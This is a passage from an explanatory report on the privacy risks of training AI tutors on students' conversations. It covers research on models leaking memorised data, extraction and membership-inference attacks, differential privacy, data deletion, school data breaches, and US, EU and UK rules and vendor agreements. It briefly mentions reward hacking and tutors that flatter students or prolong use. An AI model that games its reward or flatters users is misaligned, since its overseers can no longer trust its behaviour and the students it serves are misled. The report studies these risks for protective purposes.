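Developers often combine these routes, starting with imitation and continuing with rewards. In Pappu and colleagues' experiment, 43 to 47 percent of the ordinary code that a model had memorised through imitation remained after reinforcement learning. The model produced the personal file paths in 54.8 percent of cases before reinforcement learning. That rate stayed the same with the strongest penalty for moving away from the starting model, and fell to 12.6 percent with the weakest. Developers use this penalty to protect a tutor from reward hacking, but it would also preserve what the tutor has memorised about students.

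Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to reveal personal data it has already memorized, even when the new training data contains none. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three models on 200 email addresses of employees of Enron, a US energy company whose emails are public, excluding addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal information. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced 15.5 percent of the addresses before this training and 37 percent afterwards. It never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so it wasn't just guessing more, and it refused to answer as often as before.

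The two experiments found opposite effects, perhaps because the second rewarded the recall of rare facts. The second also used no penalty for moving away from the starting model and tested only one kind of personal data. Still, a developer who checks a tutor for leaks after imitation training should check again after reinforcement learning, even if the new training data contain nothing about students.

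### Extraction and detection since 2025

More recent work is less reassuring about prompts. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. A model that had learned maths through reinforcement learning produced some of its training questions word for word, then solved them. For some questions, the probability of the model writing the text rose from about one in 100 billion before that training to one in 100,000 after it.

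Barbero and colleagues didn't measure the share of prompts memorised in the way Pappu and colleagues did, so the two studies don't contradict each other. In a separate test on imitated text, Barbero and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise examples that resembled many others, as maths exercises do. A child's message about her mother is less likely to resemble many others. They also found that counting only close textual matches missed at least nine tenths of the memorised material. A tutor that retells a child's family story exposes the child even if it uses different words.

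A model can also reveal that a student's record was in its training data without repeating any of it. This reveals little about a student who used a general maths site, but it reveals a child's diagnosis if the tutor serves only children with a reading disorder.

In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models attempt each problem several times before and after reward-based training. Changes in the models' success and behaviour helped identify which problems the training had used, with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. The method needs the model's weights and a copy of the model from before training, so it mostly threatens tutors whose weights are public.

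*From Representation to Readout* (2026) found much weaker traces after reward-based training than after imitation. The researchers mixed 64 test problems into the training set and held back another 64. The trained model solved 17.0 percent of the included problems and 8.8 percent of the held-back ones, yet attacks based on the probability the model assigned to the text detected little. Reward-based training seems to affect the model's abilities more than its recall of the text.

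Training on more detailed feedback may expose more about the records used. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied small models that learn from comments on their replies, written by a larger model that has seen the reference answer. Attackers could detect which records the training had used. A tutor that learned from an AI coach with access to teachers' notes would carry a similar risk.

So reward-based training memorises much less of its new data than imitation does, but it still memorises some. The evidence is thin, as *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) also points out, and these experiments used code, maths problems and office emails rather than children's conversations.

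### Differential privacy

These experiments measure the leaks that researchers know how to look for. Differential privacy limits all of them in advance, by adding enough randomness to training that no single record can change the result much. The definition is

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

D and D′ are two sets of records, identical except for one extra record in one of them. M is the training procedure, and O is any set of possible finished models. ε sets how much one record may affect the finished model, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

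Let O be the set of models that would complete the girl's message about the hospital. Suppose that, without her message in the data, one training run in 1,000 would produce such a model by coincidence. With her message included and ε = 1, at most about 2.7 runs in 1,000 would produce one, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the factor is e⁸, or about 2,980, so the formula would allow every run to produce one and sets no useful limit in this case. The actual risk is usually far below what the formula allows.

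The guarantee also weakens when one student contributes several records, because ε becomes kε for k records. With ε = 1, the limit is 20 runs in 1,000 for a student with three messages, but above 100 percent for a student with seven. A developer can avoid this by treating everything from one student as a single record.

In the usual method, the training program works out how each record would change the weights, limits the size of that change, adds the changes together and adds random noise. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of students, so it affects the results for small groups most. Suppose the noise is typically five times the largest change one student may cause. Averaged over 100 students, the noise is 5 percent of that maximum, and over 10,000 students it is 0.05 percent. If the students' records produce an average change of 2 percent of the maximum, the noise is larger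 than that change in the small group but hardly matters in the large one.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, measured how much privacy protection reduced the improvement of a small model that learned from maths problems. With ε = 8, private reward-based training kept 85 to 90 percent of the improvement from ordinary training on two maths tests, but only 45 percent on a test of everyday knowledge. The amount of noise needed for ε = 1 lowered the score by at most another 1.2 points on the one maths test where the team tried it. Private imitation scored 2.3 to 3.8 points lower than private reward-based training on the two maths tests.

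These results are encouraging for tutors trained on rewards, although the guarantee covers individual problems rather than individual students. They also don't help a developer who wants to adapt a model to one student, as Yang and colleagues did with their simulators. Differential privacy for each student would prevent this adaptation because it limits what the model can learn about any one person.

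Differential privacy doesn't hide what many students have written. If 30 classmates mention the same teacher's illness, removing one student's records changes the model little, so it may still learn about the illness.

### Keeping the data in the school

A school can reduce the risk by removing identifying details from its logs before sharing them. Zhang and colleagues ran their two-stage system on a high-end laptop, where it took about 11 seconds per dialogue. At that speed, it could process 4,654 dialogues overnight, in about 14 hours, but it would be too slow for live chat. A smaller version was four times as fast and nearly as accurate on ordinary sessions, but did much worse on short sessions with ambiguous names.

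Training the tutor locally is harder because one school has too little data. Even comparing CK-12's aids for a single question takes dozens to hundreds of students per aid. Schools could use federated training, in which each school's computers train a copy of the model and send only the changes to its weights to a central server, which averages them.

Federated training avoids collecting student conversations in one large store, but the finished tutor can still memorise what it trained on, and the model changes a school shares can reveal student records if the school has few students. It therefore works best combined with differential privacy, although the noise that differential privacy adds reduces the tutor's accuracy most for small groups.

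### Removing one student

If a student asks a company to delete her data, the company can erase her log and subtract her result from an average. For example, if 70 of 100 students answered correctly and she was one of them, the new figure is 69 of 99. The company can't subtract her data from a language model's weights in the same way, because her conversation changed them slightly at one training step and every later step built on the changed weights.

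The certain way to remove a student's influence from a model is to retrain it without her data, starting from a copy saved before her data was added. A company that expects such requests can reduce the retraining by dividing students into, say, 20 groups and training a separate add-on for each. It then has to retrain only one add-on per request, though each learns from only a twentieth of the data. Removal is easier still with Yang and colleagues' individual simulators, because the team trained the shared model on other students and can delete a student's own copy.

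Training a tutor to answer "I don't know" when asked about a student is quicker, but it may only hide the information. The models in Zhang and Mireshghallah's study rarely output the email addresses they had memorised until unrelated training made them output more.

Her data may also have reached other models. A reward model trained on her ratings may have shaped the tutor, and a simulated student trained on her messages may have produced training dialogues for the next tutor. Barbero and colleagues trained new models on text they had extracted from older ones and recovered most of the original performance, so deleting a model doesn't undo what later models learned from its output. These technical limits affect what legal rights to deletion, and orders to delete whole models, can achieve.

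### A store that can be stolen

Attackers who can copy the logs don't need to extract data from a model. In spring 2026, hackers broke into Canvas, US company Instructure's platform for school and university courses and messages. Instructure disclosed a cyberattack on April 30 and restored access to one of its data services on May 3, according to SecurityWeek's *Edtech Firm Instructure Discloses Data Breach Amid Hacker Leak Threats*.

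Instructure confirmed that hackers took names, email addresses, student numbers, course records and messages, including private ones between students and teachers, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The company found no evidence that they had taken passwords, birth dates or financial data. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have data on more than 275 million people and billions of private messages, but it had a reason to exaggerate. Education Week (2026) reported that Orange County Public Schools in Florida temporarily shut off access to Canvas and warned families.

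Leaked messages are especially harmful because a school can reset a password but can't make what a child told a teacher private again. There is no sign that Instructure kept these messages to train a model, but a developer that keeps conversations for training accumulates the same kind of records and has a reason to hold them for years.

The software used to analyse stored student records can also give attackers access to them. *Mathspace Data Breach Affects 1.08 Million Students, Parents and Staff* (Waqas, September 2026) reports that hackers downloaded account data from the maths platform Mathspace through a flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis tool.

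A developer can keep less student data. A system like CK-12's requires only the question, the aid and the result, so the developer can discard any free text immediately. Training a reward model requires the conversations, but the developer could delete them once training is finished. Nobody could then use them to find out why the tutor had learned a bad habit, or to retrain it when a student withdraws.

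## Consent and the rules on training with student data

A company needs someone's consent before it trains a tutor on student records, and students are poorly placed to give it. The thirteen-year-old in the algebra example uses the tutor because her teacher set the exercise, so refusing would mean missing the practice. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that many of the classroom tools students have to use now contain AI and that students often don't know where their conversations end up. In an essay published by NEPC (2025), an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, a parent campaigner writes that children can't legally consent and that some districts require products such as iReady whether or not teachers like them.

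Parents could consent on a student's behalf, but probably nobody will ask them about training AI on the student's data. The school signs the contracts, and parents often accept one general agreement at the start of the year. One essay describes a Massachusetts district that lists 373 digital products. Reading all their privacy policies, at ten minutes each, would take about 62 hours.

Even parents who read every policy can't foresee how a company will use the data. Next year it might use their child's thumbs-up to train a reward model, or her mistakes to build a simulated student for training later AI tutors. The company may not have planned either use when the parents gave consent.

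### Three uses of the same log

A company can use the algebra log in very different ways, and the case for letting the school decide gets weaker the further the use is from the girl's own lesson.

| Use | Example | Who benefits | Who could reasonably authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the service | the tutor reads her last answer before it replies | the girl | the school, as it would choose a textbook |
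| Improving the product | the company trains the tutor to get more answers like hers right | mostly later students, and the company | the school, if it knows the details and families can refuse |
| Training a general model | the company adds her messages to the data for a model it sells to everyone | the company and its other customers | her parents, in a separate choice that doesn't affect her lessons |

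Product improvement is the hardest use to classify. A school can judge whether a tutor suits its lessons, but that doesn't obviously entitle it to give away its students' words. The girl will also have finished algebra by the time the tutor improves. "Improvement" can mean anything from fixing a crash to changing a model's weights. Most of the differences between the laws below concern this use.

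### FERPA and the "school official"

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that receive federal education money. EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure* reproduces the FERPA regulations as of September 2026. A school needs a parent's signed and dated consent before it discloses identifiable information from a student's education records, unless an exception applies. The right to consent passes from the parent to the student when the student turns 18.

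Most classroom software relies on FERPA's exception for "school officials". According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?*, the term can include an outside company that does work the school would otherwise give its employees. The school must directly control how the company uses and keeps the records, and the company may use them only for the purpose for which the school shared them.

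Answering the girl's question easily fits this exception, because a teacher would otherwise do it. Training a general model doesn't fit, because no school employs people to do that. Whether improving the tutor fits is arguable. A school could claim that developing better teaching material is part of its work, but it can't inspect a training run, so it would have little direct control in practice.

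FERPA also has a broad exception for de-identified records. A school or its contractor may release records without consent after removing everything that identifies the student, if it has reasonably concluded that nobody could recognise her. FERPA doesn't restrict training on such records, so her protection depends on how well the company can remove identifying details from a dialogue, which is difficult. Some platform logs may fall outside FERPA because they don't count as education records.

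FERPA is enforced mainly against schools. Tech Policy Press' *The case for making edtech companies liable under FERPA* explains that schools are responsible for their vendors' compliance, that the Education Department can withdraw a school's funding, and that students can't sue. If a company misuses records, the department can also bar it from a school's data for at least five years. Clarke (2026) proposes that Congress give vendors the same duties as schools and forbid vendors to train commercial models on student data.

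The Department of Education planned to propose new rules in September 2026 on what counts as an education record and on disclosures to vendors, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). A Senate HELP Committee bill, the *LIFE with AI Act*, would widen the definition of education records and let parents see parts of a vendor's contract before the school signs it.

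### What the FTC requires for children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The girl in the example is 13, so the law doesn't protect her, but it would protect a classmate under 13.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this law. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the detailed requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. A company now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC states that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

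Suppose an eleven-year-old uses an AI tutor that runs on another company's language model. The tutor's operator can send her question to that company to get a reply, because the service depends on it. To let the company also train on her question, the operator needs separate consent from her parents, and it can't deny her access to the tutor if they refuse.

The FTC's statement concerns disclosure to others, so it doesn't settle whether the operator may train its own tutor on the data it has collected. It probably may if a parent gives informed consent. In schools, however, the school usually consents on the parents' behalf. The FTC has long allowed this, but only if the company collects the information for an educational purpose and "for no other commercial purpose". Fine-tuning a tutor that the company sells to schools arguably serves both an educational and a commercial purpose.

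The FTC could have resolved this with its 2024 proposal to write school consent into the COPPA rule. The proposed definition would have let companies use the data to develop and improve the service the school had authorised. The FTC dropped these provisions to avoid a conflict with the Education Department's expected changes to FERPA. The Public Interest Privacy Center (PIPC, 2025) called this "a flimsy excuse" and argued that the decision leaves schools and parents in continued uncertainty. More rules from the FTC seem unlikely soon. In January 2026 the head of its consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

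COPPA also probably doesn't apply to CK-12 or Khan Academy, because both are non-profits and the FTC has no authority over most non-profits. Their contracts with schools can still impose similar duties.

### Orders to delete whole models

When the FTC finds that a company obtained children's data unlawfully, it can require the company to delete both the data and any models trained on it. Under a 2022 settlement with the FTC over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) had to delete the data it had collected without proper consent and any algorithms derived from that data.

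A 2023 settlement with the FTC required Edmodo, a platform for classes and homework, to delete models and algorithms built on data it had collected without consent from parents or authorisation from schools. Edmodo had used children's data for advertising and left schools to obtain the parents' consent.

An FTC order to delete models trained on student data could cover an AI tutor's reward model, the tutor trained on its scores and any simulated students built from the same records. Such an order is a much stronger deterrent than a fine because the company loses what it gained from the data. Deleting the whole model also avoids the technical problem of removing one student's data from it. But the FTC first has to discover the violation, and the company's records have to show which models used the data.

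### State law in New York and elsewhere

New York's Education Law 2-d is one of the strictest state laws. Companies that receive identifiable student data from a school may not use it for commercial or marketing purposes. The state's regulations define these purposes to include using the data to develop, improve or market products or services to students. On a plain reading, a company can't fine-tune its tutor on New York students' identifiable conversations, even if the school agrees.

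California's 2014 student privacy law restricts advertising, profiling and the sale of student data, but lets a company use the data to improve its own service. The company can also use de-identified data to improve its other educational products. A training run that is legal in California could still be illegal in New York.

New Mexico is considering a more permissive approach than New York's. Its proposed student privacy rule would allow some AI training and would not apply to contracts signed before it took effect (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*).

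### Legal bases in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for each purpose they use personal data for. Consent is one possible basis, but it has to be freely given, and under the GDPR organisations should not rely on it where there is a clear imbalance of power, such as between a school and a student who has to use its tutor. State schools therefore tend to rely on their public task, which is the work the law gives them.

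Teaching the girl is part of that task, but improving a company's product may not be. Denmark's data protection authority made this distinction in January 2024, in a case about 53 municipalities whose schools used Google's laptops and software. It accepted that schools could share students' data with Google so that it could provide the service, but found no legal basis for sharing the data to develop and improve Google's products.

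A private company can instead claim a legitimate interest in improving its tutor. It must then show that it needs the personal data and that its interest outweighs the students' rights. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's rights. The rules are even stricter for health data, such as a message about dyslexia or a mother's stay in hospital.

But if students choose a homework app themselves and the app relies on consent, a parent has to give it for a child under 16. EU countries can lower this age to 13, so the girl could agree by herself in some of them but not in others.

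The EU's data protection authorities said in a December 2024 opinion that they could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data. Companies in the United States can also lose a model for training it unlawfully.

### Mood as a reward under the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. This affects rewards based on students' moods. Meta's researchers, for example, considered using the mood of a user's next message as a sign of approval.

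The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, so a developer could not reward a school tutor for making a student's face look interested or her voice sound happy. The European Commission's guidelines count typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the text itself. A reward for a message that reads as cheerful is therefore probably outside the ban, although both kinds of reward depend on the student's mood. The guidelines apply the ban to a language app that a school requires, but not to one that someone chooses to use.

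The AI Act's high-risk uses in education include systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results only steer a student's learning. A tutor that estimates what a student knows and picks the next exercise could well qualify. Developers of high-risk systems must document their training data and provide for human oversight. If the system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs influence later training. Students who learn to coax answers out of a tutor create this kind of feedback loop.

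These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The ban on inferring emotions was already in force when the Commission made this proposal.

### The Department for Education's standards in the UK

UK data protection law is similar to the EU's and lets children consent to an online service from age 13. The Department for Education published product safety standards for generative AI in schools in January 2025 and revised them in January 2026. The standards are guidance rather than law, but schools can use them to decide what to buy.

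The standards address training partly through copyright. Students own the copyright in their original work, and a company should not train or fine-tune a model on it without their permission. For students under 18, a parent must also agree. This protects essays better than most reward signals, because nobody owns the copyright in a thumbs-up or a short answer such as "10".

Under the revised standards, developers should also avoid flattery and designs that prolong use, and should get students to attempt the work before the tutor reveals full answers. A tutor trained on ratings or session length could break these standards even if every family had consented to the training.

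### The Microsoft agreement

The broadest ban on training with student data comes from a contract. On 9 September 2026, Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The academy is the union's training centre for teachers, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund it.

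Under the agreement, Microsoft may not use data from students or teachers to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The ban covers prompts, replies, interaction logs and behavioural signals, including those collected before signing, even after Microsoft has removed names or combined many students' records. Microsoft also can't use the data as source material for artificial dialogues.

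Almost every method of learning from students would break this ban. It would rule out TeachLM's imitation of real sessions and simulated students built from real records. It would even rule out Khan Academy's check of new versions against stored conversations, because that is benchmarking. These examples only illustrate the ban's scope, since none of these developers has signed the agreement.

The agreement still allows two kinds of use. Microsoft may use the data to improve safety features, such as a classifier that detects signs of self-harm, but not to improve the general model. It may also use de-identified technical data, which the agreement calls telemetry, to improve its products, but may not use it "directly or indirectly" to train generative models.

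The boundary between telemetry and protected data is unclear. If Microsoft counted how often students reopen a chat after getting a hint, the count could be operational data about the product or a behavioural signal from students. If it is telemetry, staff could use it to choose between two prompts, as Khan Academy's staff choose between versions. Using the same count as a reward for the tutor would be indirect training.

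Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, also warns that AI models can often re-identify people by combining scattered details. In her example, a teacher's notes on dyslexia, a student's essay about a holiday and another teacher's letter together reveal who the student is.

The agreement also covers only generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for education. It leaves out general office, search and communication products, even when schools license them, so it may not protect a student who gets maths help from a general assistant.

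### How a district could enforce it

The agreement requires a district to ask for the standards, although ABC News reported that they would apply from 1 November 2026 to all schools with Microsoft contracts. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, confirms that districts can add the terms to an existing contract without renegotiating it. A district has a contractual claim only if it asks for the terms. Once they are in the contract, the district can end it over a serious breach that Microsoft doesn't fix, and can seek damages.

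Families aren't parties to the agreement, so parents who suspect that Microsoft has trained a model on their child's messages have to persuade the district or the union's academy to act. The academy can go to court immediately to stop forbidden training, but for most other breaches it first has to give Microsoft reasonable time to fix the problem.

A district can't see what went into a training run, so it is hard to check whether Microsoft has kept to the agreement. On request, a senior Microsoft officer must confirm in writing each year that the company has not trained on the protected data. The agreement also requires independent certificates, but these mostly cover security and management procedures. Microsoft doesn't yet have the certificate for managing AI and aims to get it by the end of 2027.

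The agreement runs for two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, but the ban on training with data already collected continues indefinitely. AFT calls the deal "iron-clad", but the means of checking compliance with the training ban are much weaker than its wording.

Anthropic signed a similar agreement in November, which will apply to its existing contracts with school districts, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). In September OpenAI was still in talks and Google had not said whether it would offer similar protections. The union's president and Microsoft's president now want legislation too, and argued in December that "the window of opportunity is closing" in *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too* (Weingarten and Smith, 2026).

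### What other companies promise schools

The main suppliers already promised schools some limits on training before the union's campaign.

| Product | Promise about training | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu (OpenAI) | launched in 2024 with a promise not to train OpenAI's models on conversations | whether OpenAI will accept the union's terms |
| Gemini for education accounts (Google) | since 2024, no training of Google's models on these chats | whether Google will make a similar agreement |
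| Claude for Teachers (Anthropic) | no training on what teachers enter or on the replies | whether the district has approved uploads of student work |
| Khanmigo (Khan Academy) | no training by its model suppliers on students' personal information | how Khan Academy itself may use the chats |

A school could be at fault for sharing student work with an AI company even if the company keeps a promise not to train on it. Sparks reports that Anthropic pledged to follow FERPA when it launched Claude for Teachers in summer 2026. In August, Anthropic clarified that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still break that law.

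Khan Academy's position is different because it builds on other companies' models. Those companies' promises not to train on student data don't limit what Khan Academy does with its own logs. Its tests of new versions on stored conversations count as product improvement rather than general training.

Whether these promises apply depends on which account a student uses. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini have used conversations for training unless the user turns this off. If the girl asks the same algebra question at home from a personal account, the school's terms don't apply.

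### When a product test becomes research on children

Experiments on students fall under separate rules from training. A company can keep all its promises about training on student data and still run experiments on students, because comparing two tutors doesn't require changing any model's weights.

US research ethics rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. They mainly bind studies with federal funding and the universities that carry them out. An ethics board reviews the study and normally requires a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. The rules exempt some studies of ordinary teaching methods in schools if the methods are unlikely to harm students' chance to learn required material.

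These rules usually do not cover a company that uses its own money to test two tutors and decide which one to release. A university that runs the same comparison for a journal article may need a full review because its purpose and funding are different, even though the risk to the child is the same.

In 2018, the education company Pearson added mild messages of encouragement to software used by more than 9,000 students at 165 US colleges and compared their effects without telling the students. After Pearson presented the results at a research conference, critics objected that it had treated paying students as research subjects.

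The consent needed should depend more on what could happen to the student than on who pays. If a company tests two wordings of a hint and has no reason to think either is worse, general notice to schools seems enough. CK-12's random choice of aids is close to this case, since nobody knew which aids worked.

The Turkish trial of GPT-4 tutors was riskier. The researchers had reason to suspect that unrestricted answers could harm learning, and the exam on which the GPT Base group did worse counted towards students' grades. Whether a university or a company runs it, an experiment with such a risk needs independent review, parents' permission, a rule for stopping early and a way to help students who fall behind.

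Reward training makes review harder because the tutor keeps experimenting. The Dutch system also experimented, but people had written all 20 of its prompts, so a review board could have read them beforehand. If a tutor writes its own replies during live training, nobody can read them before a child does, so a board could approve only the limits on the tutor and the plan for monitoring it.

The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment can also apply when a tutor asks about feelings or family. It restricts surveys of US students on sensitive subjects, such as psychological problems. A thumbs-up button is unlikely to count as such a survey, but questions about students' anxiety, asked to collect a reward signal, might. AASA's *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department has issued an opinion on consent under this law.

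### The case for using the data

Refusing all use of student data also puts students at risk. A school that keeps its students out of a comparison still exposes them to whatever tutor it buys. In a district with 100,000 students, a trial large enough to detect harm like GPT Base's would expose about 390 of them to the worse tutor, while an untested release could expose all of them.

Without children's data, developers also have to tune tutors on data from adults or simulated students. Adults' ratings are easy to collect, but an adult who already knows fractions is a poor judge of what helps an eleven-year-old. Simulated students are no better, since they seldom make the mistakes real students make. StudentBench tested its AI tutors on adults, so its results are weak evidence about children.

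The preamble to the Microsoft agreement states that schools are not a source for "data collection or experiments". The agreement still requires Microsoft to test its tools on diverse student populations, but bars it from using the protected data for benchmarking. Within a year, Microsoft must also fund an independent study of how well its products work for different groups. That study may use public datasets, artificial data, aggregate findings or properly authorised research. Of these, only authorised research can produce new evidence about how a particular student learns from a particular tutor.

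The Public Interest Privacy Center argues that requiring opt-in consent from parents would burden schools and leave parents to evaluate complicated risks. It also cites a warning from school superintendents that teachers might stop using the software. Opt-in consent could also skew the data. Suppose 20 percent of a school's students are learning in a second language. If 20 percent of their parents return the form, compared with 60 percent of the others, these students make up under 8 percent of the students in the training data. The tutor would then have little data from students who may need the most help. Letting families opt out keeps more of them in the data, but it counts a parent who never read the letter as having agreed.

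Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, rejects the starting point of this argument in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026). It considers the most important question to be whether students should use these products in school at all. New York City and Los Angeles have paused much of their students' AI use for a year while they study it. Children who don't use AI tutors don't need protection from untested ones, but the pauses don't stop them from using chatbots at home.

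The case for using student data is also stronger for testing than for training. A company can pay to test a tutor with students whose families have agreed to take part. At the $50 per session that StudentBench offered, a two-version trial with one session for each of 780 students would cost $39,000. The modest training run described earlier, with 400,000 conversations, would cost $20 million at the same rate. A ban on using classroom logs would therefore leave companies little excuse for releasing an untested tutor, but it would make training one on real children's reactions too expensive for most of them.
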